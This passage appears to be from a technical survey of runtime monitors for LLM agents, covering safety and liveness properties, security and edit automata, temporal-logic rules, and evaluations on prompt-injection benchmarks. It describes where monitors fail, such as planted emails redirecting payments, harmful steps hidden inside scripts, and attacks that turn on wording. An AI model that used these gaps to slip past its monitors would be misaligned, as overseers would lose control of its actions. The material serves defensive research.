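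The policy author also has to decide when a transfer counts toward the total. If the monitor adds the amount when it permits the call and the bank then rejects the transfer, the total is too high and later causes false blocks. If the monitor waits for the bank to confirm, two transfers in quick succession may both pass even though together they exceed the limit. A sensible compromise is to add the amount at once and subtract it if the transfer fails, but this requires a counter that can go down.

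Totals needn't be sums of money. Pandey and colleagues ran their live consent test on a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure overall. The agent, built on the model Qwen3-30B, did 60 runs under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

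Each disclosure served the stated purpose, so a guard that checked purposes one action at a time found no violation. The guard that tracked the total blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs, though for either set of 60, the data are compatible with a false-block rate of up to about 5%. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

A guard that adds up disclosures can enforce a limit on their sum, but someone has to decide how much each disclosure counts, which is harder than adding up transfers. The method also needs everything relevant to appear in one run, and Pandey and colleagues prove that some improper disclosures don't meet this condition.

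### Checking the rules before use

Someone writing a rule may accidentally give it conditions that contradict each other, and such a rule will never refuse anything. Cedar's analyser can find these contradictions in rules without memory. Ray asks whether software can also determine if a set of rules with memory could ever refuse an action.

Ray proves that the question is undecidable if rules can use two counters that go up and down and that the monitor can test for zero, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules, however long it runs.

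The proof relies on Marvin Minsky's classic result that a machine with only two such counters can carry out any computation, though very slowly. Ray shows how to turn any such machine into a policy. Whenever the agent performs an action called "tick", the monitor runs one step of the machine, using the policy's counters as the machine's. The policy forbids only the tick that would make the machine halt. It can therefore refuse an action if and only if the machine eventually halts, and no program can determine for every machine whether it halts.

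Nobody would write that policy to control payments, but counters that go down are common, such as a budget replenished by refunds or a count of open orders. An analyser may still succeed on many rule sets that use them, but its designers can't guarantee that it will always reach an answer.

Ray also identifies a more limited kind of rule for which the question is decidable. Counters may only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount of the current call, with a fixed number but never with another counter. An action that names a recipient may use only that recipient's counters. These limits still allow login before access, caps per recipient, daily quotas, overall quotas for a fixed list of resources, and a ban on sending after revocation.

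Once a counter has passed every number that the rules compare it with, its exact value no longer matters, because the counter never decreases. Under a cap of 5,000, the analyser can treat 5,001 and 5,000,000 as the same value, which leaves only finitely many cases. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because all recipients are subject to the same rule, and a run that takes one of them over the cap would still do so without the transfers to the others.

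With these simplifications, the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can therefore always answer it, but may take a long time because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

An author who wants this guarantee has to avoid some natural rules. "Refunds must never exceed sales" compares two totals that only go up. The gap between them can shrink as well as grow, so it behaves like a counter that can go down, and Ray shows that such comparisons can make the question undecidable again. The author also can't reset a total to zero each morning, which is why the daily cap starts a new counter instead.

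A company can still enforce rules it can't analyse. The monitor only has to update its counters and check the current action, and Ray separately characterises the policies that a monitor can enforce this way. Without an analyser, the company has to test the rules on sample runs. Testing can show that a rule is able to block an action, but a rule that never does so in testing may still block one in a run the company didn't try.

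A rule can pass the analysis without preventing the harm its author had in mind. The cap per recipient passes, for example, but it doesn't catch a total split among ten people.

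## What a monitor can prevent in a single run

Even a monitor with a complete record of the run can't make the assistant confirm its last payment, because the fault is an action the assistant didn't take. Computer scientists describe this limit by distinguishing safety properties from liveness properties.

### Safety and liveness

In this technical sense, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. For a requirement P, an infinite trace σ and its first i steps σ[..i], their definitions amount to this:

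```
safety:    if σ violates P, then for some i
           every continuation of σ[..i] violates P
liveness:  every finite trace α has a continuation β
           such that α followed by β satisfies P
```

They treat a run that ends as one whose final state repeats forever, so the definitions also cover runs that stop.

A bad prefix is a beginning of a run that already violates the policy, however the run continues. Under the cap of 5,000, the first six transfers of 900 form a bad prefix because they total 5,400. The policy "The assistant eventually confirms every payment" has no bad prefixes, because even after a hundred unconfirmed payments, the assistant could still confirm them all.

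Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement on single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "pay only approved invoices, and eventually confirm each payment", the first half is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A monitor may be able to enforce the first even if it can't enforce the second.

Of the seven test cases, the forbidden act, the missing approval and the running total violate safety properties. The leak does too, if the rule forbids the assistant to mail outsiders after reading a confidential file. The missing follow-up violates a liveness property. The hidden reason violates neither kind of property, because one can detect it only by comparing several runs.

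### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce only by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. Firewalls, operating-system kernels, and most monitors for agents work this way. Schneider's argument relies on three limits of such a monitor.

The monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce only policies that can be checked on each run separately. This excludes, for example, a policy that forbids a secret value from influencing a public one, because whether there is influence depends on what the public value would have been in other runs.

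The monitor also has no information about the future. Suppose a policy accepts "pay, confirm" but rejects "pay" alone. When the assistant proposes to pay, the monitor has to refuse, even if the assistant was about to confirm, because the run might end right after the payment. An enforceable policy therefore can't accept a run while rejecting one of its beginnings.

Finally, the monitor can only stop the run, and it has to do so at some definite point. If every finite beginning of a run is acceptable and only the infinite whole is not, there is no point at which the monitor should stop it.

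Every run that violates an enforceable policy therefore has a finite beginning that already violates it and that no continuation can make acceptable. This beginning is a bad prefix, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Schneider points out that there are also some safety properties it can't enforce.

Monitors for agents usually refuse one action and let the agent try another, while Schneider's monitor ends the run. Schneider concluded that adding the option to refuse does not change which policies are enforceable. Several monitors, such as one for payments and another for mail, can also run together and enforce all of their policies.

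When a monitor cannot enforce a policy, it can always enforce a stricter one instead. For example, banning payments guarantees that no payment goes unconfirmed, but the monitor then also refuses runs that the original policy would have accepted.

### The security automaton

Schneider also introduced the security automaton, a way to write down enforceable policies. It has a set of states, including one or more starting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and action. If the automaton has no next state for a proposed action, the monitor refuses the action.

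One of Schneider's own examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Adapted to the office assistant, the automaton needs two states:

| Current state | Read a confidential file | Mail an outsider | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read (start) | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No next state: refuse | Stay |

This automaton is equivalent to a single flag. Other automata can have infinitely many states, so they can also represent counters and registers. A real monitor has finite memory, but Schneider saw no sign that practical policies need much memory.

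### Which combinations a monitor can forbid

Unlike a list, a security automaton can forbid a harmful combination of steps without banning any of them outright. This requires that the combination be complete after a finite number of steps, and that a program can recognise from the trace when this has happened.

A monitor can use an automaton whose state is the whole trace so far. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the monitor checks whether adding it to the trace would complete a harmful combination of actions. If it would, the automaton has no next state, and the monitor refuses the action. It refuses only that action in this run, and every action in the combination remains available in other runs.

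*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the exact conditions under which a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program can enforce a policy. The policy must be a safety property, a program must be able to decide whether any given finite trace complies, and the empty trace must comply. Otherwise, the policy would be violated before the agent had done anything.

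Declarative rules can therefore cover harmful combinations in principle, but someone has to list those combinations in advance, which is difficult in practice. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which covers military planning among other uses, observes that a single action rarely breaks an agent's obligations. Compliance can depend on locations, earlier events and the content of a message all at once, so the number of combinations to consider grows quickly.

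A monitor can derive some of its rules from the task itself. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), most monitors for agents use fixed, handwritten rules and don't track how far the task has progressed. The paper's monitor derives its constraints from the conversation and tracks their state during the run. This could help when a user says "don't mail anyone until I've checked the figures", but not with a danger that neither the user nor the company has thought of.

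The monitor also has to recognise the events that make up the combination. As with a deny list, Schneider warns, the policy writer has to identify every way of sending a message. An office assistant might also send information in the notes of a calendar invitation, in a comment on a shared document or in the address of a web page it requests. If the policy writer classifies any of these as "any other action", the automaton permits the leak.

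### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can do more than stop a run. Their edit automaton can suppress actions the program attempts and insert new ones. It can therefore withhold an action while reporting success to the program, and carry the action out later.

This is enough to handle the missing follow-up. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor holds it and reports success. When the assistant then sends the confirmation, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation in that order. If the assistant never sends the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment.

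The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which are requirements that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In an acceptable run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release everything it is holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that any run in which something happens must eventually include an audit.

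The wording of the rule matters here. If one confirmation can cover all earlier payments, "every payment has a later confirmation" is a renewal property. If each payment needs its own, it isn't, as this run shows:

```
pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, ...
```

The assistant eventually confirms every payment, but after the first action at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so a monitor that keeps the original order can never release the payments. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern in programs that open and close several resources. If every run ends, every requirement is a renewal property, so the problem disappears, but the monitor might have to hold the payments until the end of a long run.

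A more serious obstacle is that actions have effects outside the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because nobody replies to a message they haven't received. Payments can raise the same difficulty when the confirmation has to include the bank's reference number, because the assistant can't write the confirmation until the bank has processed the payment.

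### Actions that can't be taken back

Ray studies monitors that don't have the option of waiting. Such a monitor, which Ray calls a gate, must decide on each action before it takes effect, and once it has allowed the action it can't undo it. Ray's theorem uses two standards that are common in this field:

- A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
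- A gate is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged, and without delay, whenever the agent's proposals comply with the policy.

A gate can usually meet one standard by refusing everything, or the other by allowing everything. Ray proves that a gate can meet both standards for a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise which finite traces contain no bad prefix. The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any questions about meaning in the policy.

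If the policy is a safety property, the gate refuses exactly the actions that would complete a bad prefix. Conversely, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then it forbids some trace that has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of this trace is also the beginning of a permitted one. If the agent proposes the forbidden trace one action at a time, the gate has the same record at each step as in a permitted trace, so a transparent gate must allow the action. It therefore allows the entire forbidden trace, which makes it unsound.

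Ray's example is the rule that every payment must have a later confirmation. Suppose the agent's first proposed action is a payment. In one run it will then confirm the payment, and in another it will do nothing more, but the gate has the same information in both. The gate is unsound in the run without a confirmation if it allows the payment, and not transparent in the run with one if it refuses.

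Having the gate decide at random doesn't help. To be transparent, the gate must allow the payment with probability one, so it also allows the payment in the run where the confirmation never comes. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help either. A different action would alter a compliant run, and an equivalent payment could still go unconfirmed.

The edit automaton avoids the dilemma only because it can delay the payment. A company that can't delay payments could replace the "pay" and "confirm" tools with a single tool that does both. The gate then allows or blocks a single action, and the assistant can't choose to do only half of it. The tool's own code has to handle the case where the payment succeeds but the confirmation fails.

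### Checking a plan before the run

The limits are different if someone knows what the agent will do. Schneider excluded such knowledge from his argument and left open how much a monitor could gain from it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) obtains some of this knowledge by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tool.

The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call and the results determine which branch comes next. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, then verifies that on every path through the plan, each call meets its tool's requirements, the plan can't get stuck, and the agent complies with the policy. In one example, an airline's policy requires an agent to verify, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. A plan that checks only the age of the booking before cancelling fails verification, and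 the agent has to repair it.

The check covers whole paths, so it can test for actions that the policy requires later. For example, a plan that pays a supplier and ends without a required confirmation would fail. But the model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so He and colleagues add a monitor that checks each call during the run. The monitor can base its decision only on what has happened so far. It can refuse a wrong step, but if the agent makes the payment and then stops, it can't make the agent confirm the payment. He and colleagues also offer a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, but this mode can't force the agent to take those steps either.

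In tests by He and colleagues on 207 tasks with four models, no run violated the written specifications, while the best alternative complied in at most 93% of runs. Perfect compliance is less surprising than it sounds, because the specifications included only rules that a monitor could enforce from the record of tool calls. The more informative result is that agents completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, because the plan gave them another way to proceed after a refusal.

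If a monitor only refuses actions, the agent may be unable to finish its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

### Events the monitor can't refuse

Schneider showed that an enforceable policy must be a safety property, but some safety properties depend on events that no monitor can stop. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) call an action controllable if the monitor can prevent it, and only observable if the monitor can record it but not prevent it, as with the passing of time.

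A monitor can enforce some safety properties but not others. It can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, because only a login can violate the rule and the monitor can refuse logins. It can't enforce a rule that requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. If nothing has been delivered three ticks of the clock after the request, the trace still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the rule and the monitor can't refuse a tick.

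Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety to require that every violation show in a bad prefix ending with an action the monitor can refuse. A policy is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and a program can decide which finite traces can still lead to a permitted run. Software can check in advance whether a policy written as a finite automaton is enforceable. Basin and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every policy written as an automaton with a stack, a memory that can grow without limit.

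Such a check can expose mistakes that are easy to overlook. In one example, a rule requires a system to undo its steps in reverse order after a failure before it does anything else. A second failure halfway through breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent this because it can only observe failures. The rule's author has to rewrite it to specify what should happen after a second failure.

Harmful combinations can also end in an event that the monitor can't refuse. Suppose the assistant gives a contractor access to a folder, and the contract then expires while the access remains. Because the contract expires on its own, the monitor has to intervene earlier, for instance by refusing access that would outlast the contract.

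### Duties and deadlines

The missing follow-up is a harm by omission. Others include failing to delete data when a customer asks and failing to warn someone about a cancelled appointment. Since no single action causes these harms, a monitor that can only refuse actions has only indirect ways to get the agent to act.

A monitor can push an agent to do its duty by forbidding all other actions until the duty is done. In an example of Schneider's, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. Such a rule can also block actions that the duty depends on. *Event Systems and Access Control* (2006) gives the example of a user who has to change a password but must log in first, which a ban on all other activity would prevent.

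A monitor for an agent might also treat the end of the run as an action. The application could reject the agent's final answer while a payment remains unconfirmed and have the model continue. "Don't finish with an unconfirmed payment" is then a safety property that the monitor can enforce by refusing the action that would violate it. This check doesn't help if the program crashes or the user closes it.

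A deadline makes clear when a duty counts as broken. "Confirm every payment eventually" is a liveness property, but "confirm every payment within an hour" is a safety property, because an hour without a confirmation is a bad prefix. If the deadline is three actions, the monitor can allow two others and then refuse everything except the confirmation. If the deadline is an hour, refusing actions doesn't stop time from passing, so the monitor can prevent a violation only by sending the confirmation itself.

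In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that distinguishes actions it can suppress, actions it can cause, and events it can only observe. One of its rules, taken from European data protection law, requires a company to delete data within 30 days of a user's request. The monitor can't refuse the request or postpone the deadline, but it can order the deletion.

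The monitor waits until just before the clock tick that would break the deadline. If the data are still there, it orders the system to delete them, and otherwise it leaves the system alone. This works only if the time between ticks is long enough for the system to report what it has done, the monitor to work out its response, and the system to receive and carry out the order.

*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that keeps a queue of duties with their deadlines. It removes each duty when the system fulfils it and acts on any whose deadline is about to pass. In tests, its maximum rate was between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second, depending on the policy, far more than a single agent's tool calls would produce.

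The 2025 paper also gives a test for rules of the form "if A happens, B must happen". A monitor can enforce such a rule only if it can suppress A or cause B. In the supplier example, the monitor could suppress the payment, but the company wants its suppliers paid, so the monitor must be able to cause the confirmation.

To do that, the monitor in both of these systems must be able to work out the details of the actions it causes from present and past events. The payment's arguments include the payee and the amount, so the monitor can fill in a standard confirmation. It can't do the same when the duty is to explain to a customer why the shop refused a refund, because the trace doesn't contain the explanation. The company could instead have the monitor alert an employee shortly before the deadline, and the employee would write the explanation.

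The monitor also needs permission to act. Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack the secret keys an action requires. A company can supply them, but this makes mistakes in the rules more dangerous, because a faulty rule may then delete needed records or send unwanted mail.

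## Temporal logic checked while the agent runs

Flags, registers, counters and deadlines each give a monitor one kind of memory. Temporal logic covers most of them in a single notation. The policy author writes a formula about what must come before or after an action, and a general engine determines what the monitor has to store. The author still has to make sure the log contains the events the formula refers to.

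### Formulas about a run

Linear temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false of a single action, such as "this is a deletion". Its operators relate the current action to the rest of the run:

```
G p          p is true now and at every later action
F p          p is true now or at some later action
p W q        p stays true until q is true, or to the end of the run
PREVIOUS p   p was true at the action just before this one
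ONCE p       p is true now or was true at some earlier action
p SINCE q    q is or was true at some action, and p is true
             at every action after that one, up to now
```

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first action. Logicians first developed this logic for runs that never end. Agents' runs do end, so monitors for agents tend to use a version for finite runs.

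With "→" for "if ... then", the rule against a missing approval is:

```
G (delete → ONCE approve)
```

An approval checked with ONCE is permanent, while SINCE lets a later event cancel it. The contract rule, which required a two-state automaton, can be written as `G (send → (not edit) SINCE approve)`. The agent may send the contract only if nobody has edited it since the lawyer approved it.

Similar rules can use operators that look forward. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises a company's travel manual, which requires a distance check before any booking. The formula `(not book) W check_distance` forbids booking until the check happens, or for the whole run if it never does. Another formula, `G (short → G (not flight))`, forbids all later flights once a check has returned less than 500 km.

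A monitor can evaluate the backward-looking operators without rereading the run. `p SINCE q` is true now if `q` is true now, or if `p` is true now and `p SINCE q` was true at the previous action. The monitor therefore stores one bit for each operator and updates it after every action.

### Adding data and clocks

The formula for deletions doesn't say which record the approval was for. First-order temporal logic adds variables that stand for values in the log, and metric temporal logic adds time windows. With both, the author can write these rules:

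```
G ∀x (delete(x)   → ONCE approve(x))
G ∀x (delete(x)   → ONCE[0,24h] approve(x))
G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))
```

The first rule requires an earlier approval of *x* before *x* is deleted. The second requires an approval within the past 24 hours. The third forbids the assistant from paying anyone it has never seen before. The event `known_payee(p)` occurs when *p* appears as a sender or recipient in the account's data. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of record 17 at 9 a.m. on Monday. Under the 24-hour rule, the assistant may delete it that afternoon but not at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

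The monitor now needs a table of approved records, as it would with registers. Under the 24-hour rule, it can drop a row after a day.

MonPoly, the monitor used by Kekatos and colleagues, takes each rule as a formula for its violation, here `delete(x) AND NOT ONCE approve(x)`. It accepts only formulas for which it can list every matching value. It would reject `NOT ONCE approve(x)` alone, because infinitely many values have never been approved. Adding `delete(x)` leaves at most one match, the record that the current action deletes.

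An approval that the assistant may use only once takes a longer formula:

```
G ∀p,a (pay(p,a) →
        PREVIOUS ((not pay(p,a)) SINCE approve(p,a)))
```

A payment of amount *a* to *p* now needs an earlier approval with no identical payment since. But if a manager approves two identical payments in advance, the formula permits only the first, because it comes after both approvals. The company can fix this by giving each approval its own number and requiring the payment to cite it.

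### Violated, satisfied or undecided

During a run, the monitor has only the beginning of the trace. A formula is violated if every possible continuation violates it, satisfied if every possible continuation satisfies it, and otherwise undecided. The verdicts can change at these points while the run continues:

| Formula | Violated | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| `G (not pay_banned)` | At the first banned payment | Never |
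| `F confirm` | Never | At the first confirmation |
| `(not send) W approve` | At a send before any approval | At an approval before any send |
| `G (pay → F confirm)` | Never | Never |

No monitor can settle `G (pay → F confirm)`, the rule against the missing follow-up, during a run, however long the run lasts. The verdict is never "violated", because the rule has no bad prefixes, and never "satisfied", because the assistant could always make another payment and stop without confirming it.

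Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, divide the undecided cases further. After an unconfirmed payment, the run currently violates the rule, but a confirmation would repair it. Their monitor, ContrAgent, compiles each formula into a finite automaton and refuses an action only if the violation would be permanent, so it lets the payment through and reports a failure if the run ends without a confirmation. That report can alert an employee but can't prevent the omission. Xiao and colleagues also note that the Datalog rules of Palumbo and colleagues can require a past condition but not a later action, so those rules couldn't report the missing confirmation.

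MENTOR represents the end of the run as an action called `done` and blocks it while the agent still has a duty to fulfil. It also shows the agent which call would bring it closer to finishing. Anand and colleagues added this advice because an agent that only receives refusals may keep proposing the same forbidden call.

ContrAgent can also separate the agent's duties from conditions that others must meet. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and require the agent to stay within them. If the service fails, the monitor still blocks the run, but it doesn't record the failure as the agent's violation.

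### What the formulas can't express

Propositional temporal logic, the version without variables, can't express some simple rules. Suppose the assistant has a tool that toggles automatic mail forwarding. If forwarding is initially off, "send confidential mail only while forwarding is off" means "send it only after an even number of toggles". A two-state automaton can enforce this rule, but no propositional formula can express it. For any given formula, once the number of toggles is large enough, adding one more doesn't change the formula's result, so it can't distinguish even from odd. The rule is easy to write if the tool's output includes the new setting, because the formula then only has to refer to the latest setting.

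Anand and colleagues point out that propositional formulas also can't express numeric ranges or arguments with unlimited possible values, so they check arguments separately with an SMT solver. ContrAgent instead keeps counters outside the logic and uses the true or false result of each comparison, such as "at most three calls so far", in the formula.

Even with variables, the logic can't add up amounts across a run. MonPoly has extra operators for this, called aggregations. Kekatos and colleagues use one to limit how often an agent may operate a device:

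```
(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d, s))) AND c >= 3
```

This counts the operations *s* on each device *d* in the past six hours and reports a violation if there are three or more. On a log written to test it, it flagged the third operation within five hours and did not flag later ones that were further apart. A cap on the total amount transferred would use a sum instead of a count. Each transfer would then need a unique number in the log, because ONCE collects a set of values and would otherwise add ten transfers of 900 to the sum as a single 900.

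Finally, a formula can refer only to events in the log. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a script, `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but the log recorded neither step because both happened inside the script. The leak raises a similar difficulty, because without labels on the data the log doesn't show what went into the mail.

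### Regular expressions over data

A temporal formula excludes some runs and permits all others. A regular expression does the opposite, by describing the permitted sequences and excluding everything else. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a policy engine from Google that uses such expressions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy in their notation might look like this:

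```
list_invoices@inv .
pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the list of invoices under a name. The predicate is a short Python function that checks the proposed amount against that list. Other symbols stand for a choice between steps, for repetition, and for two subtasks whose steps may interleave. The monitor permits a call only if the run so far, followed by that call, begins a sequence the expression describes. Here it refuses a payment attempted before the assistant has read the list, a payment to another vendor, a payment of a made-up amount, and a second payment.

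Sometimes a call fits the expression in more than one way. If the user wants the assistant to forward an invoice and answer Bob's question, a mail search could belong to either subtask. The monitor keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values, until a later call rules one out.

Regular expressions can express the forwarding rule, since `(switch . switch)*` describes exactly the even numbers of switches, but they are clumsy for writing a single prohibition. To require approval for deletions, the author has to describe everything else the assistant may do before, between and after the approval and the deletion, whereas the temporal formula includes only those two events. Temporal rules are also easier to combine, because the author can join two of them with "and". Sapien's language has no such operator, so a new rule may require a new expression.

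The expressions suit a single task better, and Sapien uses them that way. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the request is to carry out a to-do list, the policy permits fetching the list and leaves a gap that the model fills in once the list arrives. As with any safety property, an agent that stops early still complies.

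To test the policies without relying on the agent's own resistance to attacks, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tool names for each task. Toolathlon, the second collection they used, has longer tasks that involve 32 applications.

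| | Attacks ruled out by tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The gain is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there use the same tools as the user's task. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from memory. Unlike the tool lists, Sapien also restricts arguments, which a memoryless policy could do too. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as the wording of a message.

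Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without a policy. Some policies were wrong about the data. One expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Writing the policies also took time. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy.

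### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules detect attacks that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A script used keywords in the tool names to sort the recorded calls into these kinds, and MonPoly then checked the resulting log, with no agent running. R-Judge, the third collection they used, contains labelled records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour.

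| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Two other monitors, one with a computer-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the misses are unlikely to come from a fault in the engine. In 136 chains, the last action didn't belong to any of the five kinds, such as an edit to spam rules or a change to a calendar.

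The temporal part of the rules had almost no effect on which runs were flagged. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. If a log never contains an approval, "a transfer without an earlier approval" means the same as "a transfer", and a list of forbidden keywords would flag the same runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because people ask a banking assistant to move money. The collections also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test their rules with time windows only on logs they had written themselves. Those tests show that the formulas work as intended, but they don't show that the rules catch real attacks.

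In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which could give a chance to prevent it. But a rule that fires on every transfer may have been triggered by the user's own task rather than the attack.

The rule about unknown payees depends more on history. Kekatos and colleagues compare two runs in which the assistant reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the payee appears in the past transactions, but in the attack, the account number appears only in a planted email. The calls have the same names in the same order in both runs, so a rule about transfers in general has to flag both or neither, while the payee rule flags only the attack.

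Replacing the general rule for money with the payee rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0% and detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless set had only 25 runs, so the first change amounts to five runs. Across all the models in the collection, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the general rule had flagged. It couldn't have flagged any new ones, because it adds a condition to the general rule. A similar rule for unknown mail recipients had a smaller effect, reducing flagged harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

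Untrusted text can corrupt the history that such rules rely on. The weakness that Kekatos and colleagues tested disappeared when a payee counted as known only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made, and this change affected neither rate.

The detection rate on R-Judge is low for a different reason. Most of its unsafe records involve private information, false claims or bad advice, which can't be detected from the order of calls. More specific rules could catch a few of them. In one record, the agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules flagged it, but a rule requiring consent for permanent access did. Someone had to think of that rule, and Kekatos and colleagues wrote it after seeing the record.

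### Violations that span several steps

VIGIL, a system by Li, Chen and colleagues, targets violations that depend on the order of steps. Its rules come from the documentation of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents. A language model translates the documentation into six kinds of temporal statement, including "never A", "A only after B" and "after A, no C until B". These statements can use a variable to require that two steps involve the same object. An SMT solver then checks the statements against the run and identifies the offending call.

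One example comes from software that processes video for a self-driving car. The documentation requires the agent to validate any intermediate result before using it. The agent estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate without validating it, and validated only the final output. Every call was normal, and the final output passed its format check. VIGIL flagged the use of the estimate because no earlier step had validated it.

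Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a documented rule:

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The selected runs all had documentation that contained an enforceable rule, which favours a system built to enforce such rules. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 99.3% of violations and AgentSpec caught 96.7%. Memory seems to help mainly when the violation depends on history.

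Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from the translation. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment. In another study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. Harmless stand-ins replaced the external programs in that study, so the results show which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not how the agents would have responded to being blocked.

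### Monitors in live runs

A replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the rest of the run is already fixed. A live agent can ask for approval, try another call or give up, and its response determines how much the monitor burdens users. A fair test of approval rules also needs someone who can give approval. τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, has a language model play the customer. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

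In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran agents on these tasks with a monitor called Agent-C. Its language has statements such as `Before` and `After`, which can refer to arguments, earlier results and the current state of the shop's database. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and found that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into logic and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still comply.

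Agent-C does this while the model is writing the call. With an openly available model, Agent-C can discard the forbidden call and have the model continue from the point just before it. With a commercial model, it must request a new call. If the agent tries to finish while an `After` rule still requires a call, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error but doesn't make the missing call.

Combining these statements can forbid more than the author intended. Suppose a refund requires an earlier address check, and an address check requires an earlier customer lookup. These rules enforce the order "lookup, check, refund", but they also forbid an address check without an earlier lookup in runs with no refund.

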